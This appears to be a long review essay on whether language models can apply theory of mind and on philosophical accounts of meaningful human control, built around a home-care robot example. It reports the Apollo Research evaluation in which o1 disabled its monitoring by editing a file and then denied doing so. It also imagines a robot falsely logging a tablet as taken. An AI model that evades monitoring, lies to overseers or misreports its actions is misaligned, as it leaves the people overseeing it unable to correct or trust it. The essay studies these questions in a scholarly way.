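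The judgement scores need some caution because the main character never knows the hidden fact, so the right answer is always "no" on awareness and "reasonable" on judgement. A model that tended to answer negatively would do well on awareness and badly on judgement, regardless of how well it understood other minds. The behaviour question avoids this problem by offering a choice between two actions. GPT-5's drop from 98.5 per cent on awareness to 64.4 per cent on behaviour is therefore better evidence of a gap than its 40 per cent on judgement.

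In one example of this mistake, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the box to the community garden. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and call animal control. When the researchers told it to think step by step, it wrote that the snake was hidden, then that the snake was dangerous, and again concluded that the neighbour would stay away. The steps never addressed whether the neighbour knew about the snake.

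The most effective remedy in the experiments was to repeat the awareness question and the model's own answer in the prompt before asking what would happen next. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 67.0 to 96.9 per cent on behaviour and from 24.9 to 84.1 per cent on judgement. GPT-4o reached 82.8 per cent on behaviour but only 42.2 per cent on judgement. A general instruction to consider everybody's mental state made little difference. These models could usually state the relevant fact about Mary, but often didn't use it unless it was included in the prompt.

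*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports the same gap in three small models with public weights. On the SimpleToM stories, Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4 per cent on awareness and 28.9 per cent on behaviour. Gu and colleagues had reported 88.1 and 38.5 per cent for the same model, so the size of the gap depends partly on how researchers run the test.

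Such a model may be unable to reason from a belief to an action, or it may have the ability and fail to apply it. A reminder raised Llama's behaviour score to 63.2 per cent, and adding a little training on a related question raised it to 69.7. This suggests that ordinary testing understates what the model can do, although Saxena and colleagues caution that the help may also have supplied some of the missing knowledge. Giving Llama a related question with its answer raised its behaviour score to 66.0 but lowered its judgement score from 26.2 to 14.0, a drop that a developer who checked only the behaviour score would have missed.

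The models did even worse at tracking changes of mind. In a test of how people's mental states develop from scene to scene, with seven or eight possible answers to each question, Llama scored 19.7 per cent, or 32.6 per cent when given examples with answers. GPT-oss-20B scored 13.0 per cent, about the same as guessing, and nothing the researchers tried raised its score above 14.4 per cent. A robot needs this ability to work out whether a man has changed his mind about his tablet.

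### Do newer models understand people better?

In *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Aoshima and Akiyama (2025) asked whether theory of mind develops from one version of a model to the next, as it does in children as they grow. They wanted to know whether models could deceive their overseers, which seems to require some grasp of what those overseers believe. They compared 11 models released between July 2023 and October 2024: three Llama models from Meta, four Phi models from Microsoft and four models from Mistral AI. All were small, with between 1.4 billion and about 8 billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers).

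The easiest questions tested plain reading, such as which room a stethoscope was in at the start of a story. The next group tested hints and irony. In one item, George arrives at Angela's office after a long, hot subway journey. When she starts on business, he interrupts to tell her how long and hot the journey was, hinting that he wants a rest first. The hardest questions involved false beliefs, including those of people whom a seller had deceived. For each item, the researchers divided the probability that the model gave to the correct letter, A or B, by the total for both letters, so that guessing would average 0.5.

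Reading was the easiest task for every model, and every model averaged below 0.6 on the false-belief questions. Reading scores improved over successive versions in all three families. Scores on the questions about deceived buyers fell in the Llama and Phi families, but both kinds of false-belief score improved in the Mistral family.

The researchers also compared five models before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and safety policies. After post-training, all five scored higher on reading and lower on deceived buyers. Llama-3-8B, for example, rose from 0.56 to 0.85 on reading but fell from 0.36 to 0.20 on deceived buyers.

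The false-belief questions explain much of this pattern. The researchers took them from SimpleToM's behaviour questions, such as what Emily will do with a jar of peanut butter when she doesn't know it has been recalled, so the study tested whether models use a belief rather than whether they can state it. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the 11 models, does well when asked directly what people are aware of. The study shows that the use of beliefs didn't keep pace with reading in two of the three families, but it leaves open whether the ability to state them did.

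Later work largely supports that narrower conclusion. Saxena and colleagues found the same weakness in other small models, and GPT-5 does better but doesn't close the gap. The exact scores deserve less weight because the tests had only 14 to 80 items each and the models had to answer without reasoning first.

Aoshima and Akiyama also conclude that none of the 11 models has the abilities needed for scheming. That doesn't follow, because a low score on these tests is poor evidence that a system can't evade its overseers. Their own paper describes how Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, placed o1 in situations where it could rewrite a file to disable its monitoring and then deny having done so. The model showed every kind of scheming the testers looked for, yet it scores only 58.8 per cent on SimpleToM's behaviour questions. A system can edit a file without being able to predict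 what Mary will do at the till, just as the thief Hannah could escape notice without a concept of seeing.

### Taking part instead of watching

Tests based on stories make the model an onlooker. Van der Meulen and colleagues point out that children's scores on these tests correlate with other milestones in their social development, but that no comparable evidence exists for language models. They also report that models did much worse when they had to take individual characters' perspectives in a dialogue, and tended to reason as if characters had information they never received.

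Games can test a model as a participant. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk and an employer decides whether to inspect. People and models played the employee for 150 rounds against a computer program that adapted to what the employee seemed to expect. GPT-5 averaged 26.6 points a round, about the same as the 67 human players, while Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 14.2. In rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication, GPT-5 did better than people.

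This shows skill, but not necessarily a good model of the opponent. When the researchers told Gemini to predict the employer's choice before making its own, its average rose to 22.4, even though its predictions were right less than half the time. Also, the opponents were programs with fixed rules and clear payoffs, which makes them much easier to model than an old man who is tired of taking his tablets.

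Cooperation requires keeping track of what a partner doesn't know. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of the same model different professions and asked them to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose one is a baker, the other is a sailor, and the words are "oven", "deck", "salt" and "time". If each knows the other's profession, both should choose "salt", which suits both professions. If only the baker knows the other's profession, the baker should choose "deck". If neither knows, the best choice is "time", a common word unrelated to either profession.

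The study tested 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose as expected almost every time when both players knew and when only one did. When only one knew, most other models succeeded about 20 to 30 per cent of the time, mainly because that player didn't allow for its partner's ignorance. When neither knew, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to think about the other player's knowledge. Most failures in that case came from a player choosing a word that suited its own profession.

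These results probably overstate the ability of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, because it also wrote the scenarios and because a copy of oneself is unusually easy to predict, as Winfield found with his imitating robots. Still, the weaker players acted as though the other party shared their information, which is much the same mistake the models made in Mary's story.

More reasoning doesn't reliably fix this. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) finds that models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1, generally do no better on theory of mind than similar models without that training, and that limiting their reasoning can help. On SimpleToM, by contrast, DeepSeek-R1 has the highest judgement score of any model, but telling o1 to put in more effort raised its behaviour score by only 1.4 points.

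### Which mistakes a user would notice

Current models are good at answering direct questions about who knows what in a short story, and the best of them can match people in games with clear rules. They are less reliable at taking into account, unprompted, what a person doesn't know. This is a serious weakness in an assistant, which often has information its user lacks.

A user can catch some of these mistakes easily. SAMI, a software agent at Georgia Tech, reads students' introductions and recommends classmates with similar interests. Kim, Islam and Goel, writing in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), give the example of a student who writes that she works in Atlanta but was born in Seoul. SAMI records Seoul as her current location. She can notice the mistake from her recommendations, because she knows where she lives, and correct it. SAMI's users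 often asked for such corrections.

The gap between stating what a person believes and using that knowledge is harder to detect, because the obvious test is to ask the machine. Suppose a nurse asks the home-care robot whether the old man realises that Panadol is paracetamol. If the robot resembles the models in SimpleToM, it may well answer correctly that he doesn't. But when he asks for Panadol an hour later, the robot may still treat his request as informed. The nurse would have gained confidence in the robot from its answer, even though the man was no safer.

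Fluent conversation may add to that confidence. Van der Meulen and colleagues cite evidence that people see robots as more human when they use human speech patterns, and they warn designers not to encourage unfounded assumptions of this kind. A record of the machine's reasoning can help, since a careful reader of GPT-4o's answer about the snake could see that it left out what the neighbour knew. But somebody has to read the record before the robot acts, and the man himself is unlikely to catch the mistake because he would have to know that the two drugs are the same.

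## Control as responsiveness to human reasons

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that control depends on how a system's behaviour relates to people's reasons. This is a higher standard than the power to start and stop a machine. An old man has that power if a home-care robot brings him Panadol when he asks and stops when he tells it to. By the paper's standard, he could give every order himself and still not control what happens.

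### Guidance control

The account of control as responsiveness to human reasons comes from the debate about free will, where philosophers ask how people can be responsible for actions that have causes outside them, such as genes or upbringing. Fischer and Ravizza argued in 1998 that responsibility requires *guidance control*, not the power to escape such causes. A person has guidance control when the mechanism that leads them to act is their own and responds to reasons.

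A mechanism is "moderately reason-responsive" if, in a broad enough range of circumstances, it lets the person recognise strong reasons for or against an action and act on them. Someone with agoraphobia may recognise that he should go out to help a neighbour in the street, but his phobia keeps him from acting on that reason, so he lacks guidance control.

The mechanism is a person's own if she has taken responsibility for it. She has to see that her decisions affect the world and that other people may praise or blame her for this, and her evidence has to support both views. Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin has knowingly chosen a random mechanism, so she can't shift responsibility for the decision to the coin. The reasons a brainwashed person responds to are somebody else's, even if she responds to them perfectly well.

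Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend these conditions to actions that people carry out through machines. When a commander acts through a weapon, or a patient through a robot, the machine becomes part of the mechanism that leads to the action. Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, and ownership the tracing condition.

### The two conditions

The tracking condition requires a system to respond "demonstrably and verifiably" to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, however many layers of software separate a person from the final effect.

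The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose somebody is watching a Wimbledon final that Federer is about to win against Nadal, and she goes to make coffee. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster shows last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. She comes back, sees him serving for the match and switches off. Play later resumes, and he wins. Her belief that he is the champion is true and reasonable, but she doesn't know it, because she would have believed it even if he had lost. For Nozick, a belief counts as knowledge only if it follows the facts, as a thermometer reading follows the temperature.

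A system under meaningful human control has to respond to both facts and reasons. It has to register whether there are children near a target, and behave differently if the relevant people's reasons change. A record of correct behaviour doesn't prove that a system does this. One image classifier learned to distinguish wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It classified new pictures correctly, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. To find out what a system tracks, we have to ask what it would do if the usual sign were present without the thing it indicates, or the thing were present without the sign.

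Tracking doesn't have to be perfect. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the required level depends on the setting, so a healthcare robot should respond more to signs of distress than a robot in a shop should. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) also treat tracking as a matter of degree in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*.

The tracing condition requires at least one person among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, two things: (a) what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world, and (b) that other people may have legitimate moral reactions towards them, such as blame, because of these effects and their own role. Similarly, we hold a drunk driver responsible for a crash because of the earlier decision to drink, even if the driver was incapable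 of controlling the car when it crashed. With machines, the person responsible may be somebody else, such as a designer.

### From turning right to getting home

This leaves open which reasons a system should track. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, sort them using the example of cars that either a human or a machine can drive. If such a car turns right, several of its driver's reasons may explain the turn: wanting to turn right, to leave the motorway, to get home, to go to bed early and to do well at work the next day.

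Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call the reasons at the start of this list *proximal* and those towards the end *distal*. Proximal reasons are usually simpler and closer in time to what the system does, while distal reasons affect its behaviour only through more proximal ones. The scale extends beyond the driver's plans to values and social norms, so it also covers the reasons of lawmakers and society. Only the order of the reasons matters, so when someone on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars, the intention to steer is still the most proximal reason, even though the vehicle takes about 14 minutes to respond.

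In 2016 the sensors of a Tesla Model S in "autopilot" mode failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road, and the car hit it, killing the Tesla's driver. The company said in its defence that he hadn't been monitoring the car, despite several warnings to take the wheel. The car was under control if we consider only the driver's proximal reasons. It drove itself because he let it, and it would have braked if he had.

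But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car failed to respond to this in two ways. It didn't detect that he was in no position to take over, and then it didn't detect the lorry. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that the car could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane when he didn't react to its warnings. Work on such vehicles continues at Delft, including Suryana's (2026) dissertation on reason-responsive driving, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*.

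### Does tracking require a model of the mind?

One argument for giving a system a model of the person is that commands rarely mention distal reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio observe that people often have a distal reason without any proximal ones. A passenger who takes a taxi home has no view about which lane to use, and doesn't add "without hitting a lorry" to "take me home". As machines take over more of the work, more instructions will leave such things unsaid, and systems will need another source of information about what the person cares about. A model of the person is an obvious candidate.

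Some of the people whose reasons matter never give the system a command. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, attribute many of the difficulties of city traffic to the limited ability of people and automated vehicles to understand each other's intentions. A pedestrian at the kerb may be about to cross or waiting for a friend, and the car may have to start braking before her intention is clear.

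However, tracking requires only that behaviour change with the relevant reasons, and a very simple device can do this if its designers anticipated those reasons. Suppose the man keeps his painkillers in a locked dispenser that records the active ingredient of everything it releases and won't release the same ingredient twice within four hours. When he asks for Panadol, it stays shut. The dispenser doesn't represent his beliefs, yet here it does better than the robot at serving his standing wish to take his medicine safely. Butterfill and Apperly's example of avoiding poison by smell works in much the same way.

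Designers can also change a system's surroundings so that difficult cases don't arise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that separate lanes could keep a car under meaningful human control even if it can't interact safely with cyclists. Fixing the Tesla's problem requires only a rule about unanswered warnings, not a theory of what the driver was thinking.

The dispenser fails when his reasons change in ways its designers didn't expect. If he wants to give a tablet to a visitor with a headache, the dispenser stays shut, much as the Harpy can't call off an attack when people walk up to the radar. So tracking requires a model of the mind only where the relevant reasons vary too much for designers to anticipate and people don't state them. This is true of much of home care, but perhaps not of the most dangerous parts.

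A richer model also makes it harder to show that a system responds to reasons "demonstrably and verifiably". An engineer can test the dispenser's rule in an afternoon, but a robot that relies on a language model is much harder to test, because the model may correctly state what a person believes and then fail to use that information. A robot that infers people's reasons from their behaviour also depends on people acting as they intend, and Santoni de Sio and colleagues report preliminary results in which drivers' intentions didn't always match what they did.

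### Misreading as a failure of tracking

The test that exposed the wolf classifier also shows that the robot does not track human reasons. Two men might each ask it for Panadol an hour after taking paracetamol. One knows that they are the same drug and has decided to take more anyway, while the other thinks they are different drugs. A system that tracked the men's reasons would at least tell the second man about his mistake. The robot treats both men alike because it responds to the request, which usually goes with an informed wish, just as the classifier responded to snow, which usually appeared with wolves.

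A robot can misread a person who has no false beliefs. Suppose the man has said that he wants to keep dressing himself for as long as he can. His fingers are stiff, so every morning he asks the robot to button his shirt because it is quicker. The robot does so each time, and after six months he can no longer manage the buttons himself. The robot missed his standing wish, which he saw no need to repeat, and a log of his requests would not show this failure because the robot fulfilled every one.

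*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses a rule that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed for such conflicts. A system should follow the most proximal reason that doesn't conflict with a more distal one. In their example, Lucy is on her way home and wants to drive the car herself. The car lets her, but when she fails to slow down for an obstruction, it takes back control, because safety is the more distal reason.

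The rule works for Lucy because almost nobody wants to crash. It works less well for the man with the shirt. If he is late for his brother's funeral and wants help with his buttons, a robot that always put the distal reason first would refuse. The result is worse with the heart tablet. If the robot assumes that his standing wish is to stay healthy, the rule requires it to disregard his refusal, and crushing the tablet into his tea starts to seem justified. Always putting distal reasons first protects people from being misread but encourages the robot to override them. It also favors the reasons for which the robot has the weakest evidence, since people state their proximal reasons and mostly leave the robot to guess the distal ones.

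### What somebody has to understand

Tracing requires someone to understand the system's capabilities, but Kozlovski points out that this could mean knowing how the system usually behaves or having expert knowledge of its inner workings. The requirement is deliberately vague so that it can fit different settings. Santoni de Sio and colleagues include both practical skill and theoretical knowledge, and hold that the more of each people have, the more meaningful their control is.

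When a system acts on a model of a person, its effects depend on the wishes it attributes to that person. A nurse who knows only that the robot fetches medicine on request cannot foresee the second dose. She could foresee it if she knew that the robot cannot represent a man who mistakes one drug for two different drugs. So tracing seems to require that somebody understand which kinds of beliefs and wishes the model leaves out. Requiring somebody to also know the robot's estimate of the man's wishes at every moment would be excessive, because people can foresee a machine's possible effects without following each of its calculations.

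One person also has to meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. None of them satisfies the tracing condition. The same could easily happen in home care if the manufacturer knows the limits of the robot's model, but the nurse responsible for the patient believes that the robot understands him.

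Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a scoring method for automated driving that could hide cases where no one person understands both the system and their own responsibility. It rates each person on a six-point scale for operational control, involvement, understanding of the system, and understanding of their own responsibility. The method takes the highest score anyone achieves in each category, and the lowest of these four is the final result. If a manufacturer had full marks for understanding the system and a nurse had full marks for understanding her responsibility, the method would give full marks in both categories, even if neither person met both requirements. It would be better to take the lower of each person's two scores for understanding and then use the highest of these.

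Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also think that users have a duty to check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, as a pilot should before flying with automatic collision avoidance. Designers have a duty to make such checks possible. For the robot, this could mean providing a readable list of the desires it attributes to the man. The nurse would still need to test how the robot uses that list, for example by asking for Panadol on his behalf after he has had paracetamol and seeing whether the robot objects.

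### Whose reasons, and which ones

The theory requires only that the reasons a system tracks be human. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control while following the reasons of its designers or of legislators, even if those reasons are bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions. Her control makes her guilty but doesn't make the attack acceptable. Similarly, a care robot that followed its owner's wish to save money on nurses could be under the owner's control and not the patient's.

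Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that deciding whose reasons count is mostly a task for society, and that nobody should permanently standardise the answer. This is reasonable for a general theory, but before a care robot starts work, its designer needs to know whose wishes it should infer, and will end up deciding by default if nobody else does.

A second difficulty is whether a system should track the reasons people have or those they ought to have. Philosophers call the reasons people act on *motivating* reasons, and the considerations that really count in favour of an action *normative* reasons. If a woman takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. Writers on meaningful human control often blur this distinction by using "reasons" to mean intentions, plans, goals and values.

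Veluwenkamp argues that tracking has to concern normative reasons, because the theory gets its plausibility from accounts of individual responsibility such as Fischer and Ravizza's. A drug addict acts on her desires, but on those accounts she lacks control because she can't respond to the good reasons for stopping.

On this view, the Panadol case requires less insight into the man, which is an advantage for a machine with a poor model of people. The fact that he has just taken the same drug is a reason for him not to take more, whatever he believes, so the robot could respond to that reason by knowing about drugs. But many normative reasons depend on facts about the person. How much dizziness he should accept for the sake of his heart depends partly on what he cares about, which the robot still has to guess.

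Kozlovski objects with the example of a gambling addict who tells his car to take him to a casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. This is a terrible decision, but it isn't obvious that the car should refuse. But if a passenger told the car to run over a neighbour's flower bed in revenge, refusing would seem quite sensible. One proposal that Kozlovski discusses would set explicit moral limits on what a car considers, so that it stays off lawns but never evaluates a passenger's reasons for choosing a destination.

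A defender of normative reasons could also reply that adults have good reason to want to run their own lives, so the gambler's instruction is itself a normative reason for the car to go. This seems right, but the car would then have to find out what he wants and give it weight even when he is wrong, which is much of what the proposal was meant to exclude.

Veluwenkamp also identifies a problem for his own view. According to classical utilitarianism, everybody has the same moral reason, which is to bring about as much happiness as possible. If all reasons are shared in this way, none belongs to the patient rather than the nurse or the manufacturer, so we can't identify who is in control by asking whose reasons the robot tracks. Veluwenkamp prefers to let the tracing condition alone determine who is responsible. This may settle whom to blame, but tracking then tests only whether the robot behaves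 well, and a robot could treat the patient well without giving him any say. For the patient to be in control, the robot must also respond to the reasons he actually has, including some mistaken ones.

### When the reasons don't settle the choice

Even if everybody agreed on whose reasons count and which of those reasons matter, the reasons might not determine what to do. Kozlovski calls this *reasons underdetermination*. It occurs when the reasons make neither of two options better, but don't make them equally good either. Joseph Raz's example is a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. If the careers were equal in value, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer should settle the choice, but it usually doesn't. Kozlovski also cites the choice between an operation that prolongs life but causes severe pain and a shorter life without pain.

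The heart tablet may be a milder case of this choice. It protects the man's heart but makes him dizzy, and there may be no fact about which matters more. Many models of people cannot represent the absence of such a fact, because any two numbers in a reward function are either equal or one is larger. A robot that uses such functions can be uncertain which option he prefers, but it will assume that more observation could resolve the uncertainty. If it has to act, it may choose the tablet by 0.52 to 0.48 and treat that small difference as something it has learned about him.

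Kozlovski argues that ranking reasons by proximity doesn't solve the problem, because giving each reason a numerical "proximity value" would presuppose a common unit that may not exist. He gives the example of an officer deciding how to deal with mutinous soldiers, where justice competes with expedience and deterrence with reconciliation, and no calculation would reveal the best response. This objection is a little unfair to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who only need to put reasons in order, and who order them by closeness to behaviour rather than by importance. But an order doesn't help when equally distal reasons conflict, such as a healthy heart and a clear head.

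Kozlovski mentions several possible responses without settling on one. The system could detect such cases and refer them to a human. If they are common, referring them all would make the system tedious to use, though a robot could reasonably choose between a banana and a pear for pudding by itself and ask about the tablet. Detecting these cases is harder, because a robot whose model always ranks one option higher has no sign that the case is special.

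Another response is *precisification*, arbitrarily choosing one precise version of a vague standard. For instance, a designer could decide that the best outcome for the man is the one that gives him the most years of life. The robot would then have a clear answer, but it would come from the designer's choice and not from anything the man thinks.

The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that when reasons run out in this way, people can commit themselves to one option and so create a new reason for it. If the man decides that he would rather be steady on his feet than live longer, his decision settles the question. The robot can remember and follow that decision, but it can't make the commitment for him. Predicting what he would decide can't replace the commitment either, because on Chang's view the reason doesn't exist until he decides.

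Underdetermination also makes it harder to trace a decision to someone who can answer for it. Kozlovski imagines a meal planner that explains that it chose a banana over a pear because the banana is creamy. When the user asks why this matters more than the pear's sweetness, the planner can only repeat its explanation. Similarly, the nurse might read in the robot's log that it gave the man his tablet because he wishes to stay healthy. This is true, but if the robot had withheld the tablet, it could just as truthfully have recorded that he wishes to avoid feeling dizzy. To answer for the decision, she would need to know the reasons against giving the tablet and how the robot, or its designer, weighed them against the reasons for giving it.

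## Control as power over goals and outcomes

Because it is hard to decide whose reasons count and how to weigh them, some writers instead judge control by how much risk a machine poses, what limits people set before it started, or whether people achieve what they set out to do. Their conclusions about the home-care robot often differ from those of the reasons-based account, and from one another.

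### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue that the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. They define such a gap as a case where an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, yet nobody can blame any human for it. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame somebody. But nobody can have a reason to do something impossible, a principle known as "reason implies can". So whenever blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame somebody.

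In principle, an artificial agent could itself be to blame for a harm. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks provisionally treat companies as moral agents that can be blamed, but a home-care robot doesn't understand morality well enough to deserve blame. When a robot causes harm, either the harm was a blameless accident, as when a careful driver crashes because the sun is in her eyes, or somebody is indirectly to blame, such as an engineer who was negligent years earlier. A company that used a robot to escape blame would be blameworthy for that choice.

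Defenders of responsibility gaps can avoid the contradiction by changing the definition. For Himmelreich, there is a gap when a machine without moral understanding does something nobody is responsible for, but a human who did the same thing would have been responsible. This definition doesn't require blame to be fitting. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that an adult is the wrong comparison, because such a machine is more like a young child, and we don't blame young children.

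But the comparison with children also helps the defenders. If a four-year-old gives her grandfather the wrong tablets, his family won't blame her, but they will want to know who left her in charge of the medicine. With a robot, the answer may be that hundreds of people each did a small part of the work carefully. The family would then have nobody to turn to, and it seems reasonable to call this a gap even if nobody deserves blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks acknowledge other useful conceptions of a responsibility gap, so their argument defeats one definition but leaves much of the worry unanswered.

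They think the real problem is a *control gap*. An agent has this gap if and only if its actual causal control "falls short of the moral control it should have or emulate". Moral control is roughly Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control, the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A robot that lacks this ability can still emulate it, meaning that its designers can make it behave as if it had the ability.

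How much moral control a machine needs depends on the risk it poses. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that an agent has a control gap exactly when it exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk. Critics object that this would permit any machine that makes fewer mistakes than people do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that the standard for machines may be stricter, because we forgive some flaws in people as part of being human.

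By this definition, a partial model of a person isn't in itself a control gap. A robot that is wrong about which biscuits the old man likes poses no serious risk. But if it can't represent his belief that Panadol and paracetamol are different drugs, it may have a control gap as soon as it gets access to his medicine, even if he never asks for Panadol. The definition is useful because designers can look for the gap before anyone takes a double dose.

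The people who design, make and regulate the machine have a duty to close such gaps, which they could do by turning it into a genuine moral agent or by giving its operators meaningful human control. They could also reduce the risk with technical barriers, such as the locked painkiller dispenser, or with rules about where people may use the machine. If the man can get painkillers only from the dispenser, the robot models him no more accurately than before, but its errors about him can no longer lead to an overdose.

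The first of these remedies shows how far the definition is from the usual idea of control. A robot with full moral agency would have no control gap, even if nobody could direct it. As a moral agent, it would presumably listen to the old man, but he would depend on its good character. The definition concerns a machine's control over its own conduct, and human control over the machine is only one way to make up for a lack of it.

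### Limits set before the machine starts

Wood (2026) argues that people can control even "off-the-loop" weapons, which select and attack targets after launch without anyone being able to guide or stop them. If control meant that a person had to direct each attack, requiring human control would rule out anti-missile defences that already work without one.

Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the *policy loop*, in which people define the rules a weapon will follow, and the *firing loop*, in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks people need to be in the policy loop. Suppose an anti-tank weapon uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to find its targets, and can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites, or send it into farmland only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be using heavy machinery. She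 can also require several sensors to agree before it attacks. Some risk remains, but a soldier also has control over a grenade he throws into a building without being certain who is inside.

Wood calls a system *will-extending* if its users understand it well enough to foresee what it will do and limit the possible outcomes. A *will-offloading* system leads people to hand their judgement over to it. His main example of will-offloading is software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets. Because the recommendation comes first, it affects how the person thinks about everything afterwards, and someone who trusts the software more than herself may approve whatever it suggests. A person who authorises every strike may therefore have less control than one who launches a weapon and can't call it back.

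Wood also considers a machine with a partial model of a person, a smart thermostat that estimates how warm he feels, allowing for his clothes and the sunlight on him. It adjusts his office so that it always feels like 72 degrees Fahrenheit (about 22 Celsius) to him. When he wears a thick sweater, the thermostat cools the room, but a colleague coming to a meeting there has a medical condition, and the cold could make him ill. The thermostat does not respond to a moral reason that Wood himself would recognise, so it fails the tracking condition. Wood says it is still under his control and he simply forgot to allow for his colleague.

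This is convincing because Wood chose the target himself and knows that the thermostat serves only his own comfort. Things are different if the old man goes into hospital for a month and tells the robot to look after his flat and "do what I would want". The robot might water his plants, but it might also throw away his late wife's letters because he hasn't opened the drawer they are in for years.

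The man gave his instruction before the robot did anything, whereas software that recommends a target waits for approval afterward. But his instruction hardly sets a policy, because it leaves the robot to form one from its model of him. He can't foresee the result without knowing what that model contains, so by Wood's test of foresight he has offloaded his will, even though he believes he is extending it.

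He could regain control by adding limits. If he tells the robot to throw nothing away, spend no more than £50 and let in nobody but his daughter, he can roughly foresee the worst that could happen. The robot then uses its model of him only for small matters. These limits work however inaccurate that model is, provided the robot can recognise when it is about to break one.

A robot that keeps learning about the man raises a further problem, because Wood's argument assumes that people have ultimate control over a machine's program. He says this assumption excludes systems that learn while in use, which may include his own thermostat if it continues to learn about his clothes. The manufacturer could freeze the robot's model of the man before delivery, but then the robot couldn't learn that he had changed his mind.

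### Setting goals and reaching them

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that writers on losing control of AI rarely explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of states, that somebody desires. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, and somebody who plans to get rich by winning the lottery isn't in control of getting rich.

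The definition concerns people's power over what they care about, and a machine is only one means to that power. People can therefore lose control without any machine gaining it. For example, a court could lose control of its cases if it received more AI-generated fake evidence than it could check.

Control in this sense requires four things. People must be able to set and change their goals, and they need a system with a working control loop. The system must also have enough capacity to deal with any obstacles, and the goals of its parts must support the goals of the whole.

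The control loop comes from engineering, where control means making some output behave as desired by adjusting an input. A heating system is a simple example. If the target temperature is r and the measured temperature is y, the error is

e = r − y

A simple controller sets the heating in proportion to this error. With a target of 20 degrees and a reading of 17, the error is 3, so the heater runs. As the room warms, the error shrinks and the heater's output falls. If somebody opens a window, the reading drops and the output rises again, so the controller doesn't need any information about windows. Engineers call this *feedback*, because each action affects the next measurement.

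Chin and colleagues divide the loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention, and find the same pattern in theories of management. Managers measure what is happening, compare it with what should be happening and change people's behaviour if the two differ. A company can set its lorry drivers' routes and pay them a bonus for arriving on time, even though it doesn't steer the lorries itself.

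When a robot has to infer what somebody wants, the target r in the loop is its estimate of the man's wishes rather than a number on a dial. In misreading, the estimate is wrong, so the robot may work perfectly and record almost no error while it brings him something he doesn't want. In overriding, he tries to change the target and the robot treats this as noise. Influence is possible because the robot can reduce the error by changing what the man wants, as well as by changing the world to match it. If the room is too cold for him, the robot could warm it, which is all a heater can do, or persuade him that he likes it cold.

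Chin and colleagues cite a theorem by the cyberneticists Conant and Ashby, which they take to mean that a good decision-maker needs a good model of whatever it is trying to influence. A care robot would therefore need a model that includes the person it cares for, though the model has to capture only the features that matter for control.

Ashby's law of *requisite variety* concerns the range of responses available to a system. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks what Chin and colleagues call *intrinsic* variety. If it is powerful enough but someone has capped its output to save fuel, it lacks *effective* variety, the range of responses a system will actually use. The language models that could state what Mary didn't know often failed to use that information, which is a similar problem.

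People can lose variety too. Chin and colleagues report randomised trials by Liu and others in which people worked with an AI assistant until the researchers withdrew it without warning. They then solved 57 per cent of a set of fraction problems, while people who had never had an assistant solved 73 per cent. The sudden withdrawal may account for some of the difference, and the trials don't show that the loss lasts. But the result resembles the case of the man who, after six months of help, can no longer button his shirt and so achieves his goal of being dressed every morning only while the robot is there.

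A system's parts can also work towards the wrong goals. If a delivery company pays its drivers for each parcel they scan at the right address, a dishonest driver can scan the parcels and keep them. Similarly, a robot that aims to record every tablet as taken could mark one as taken even though the man has hidden it under his saucer.

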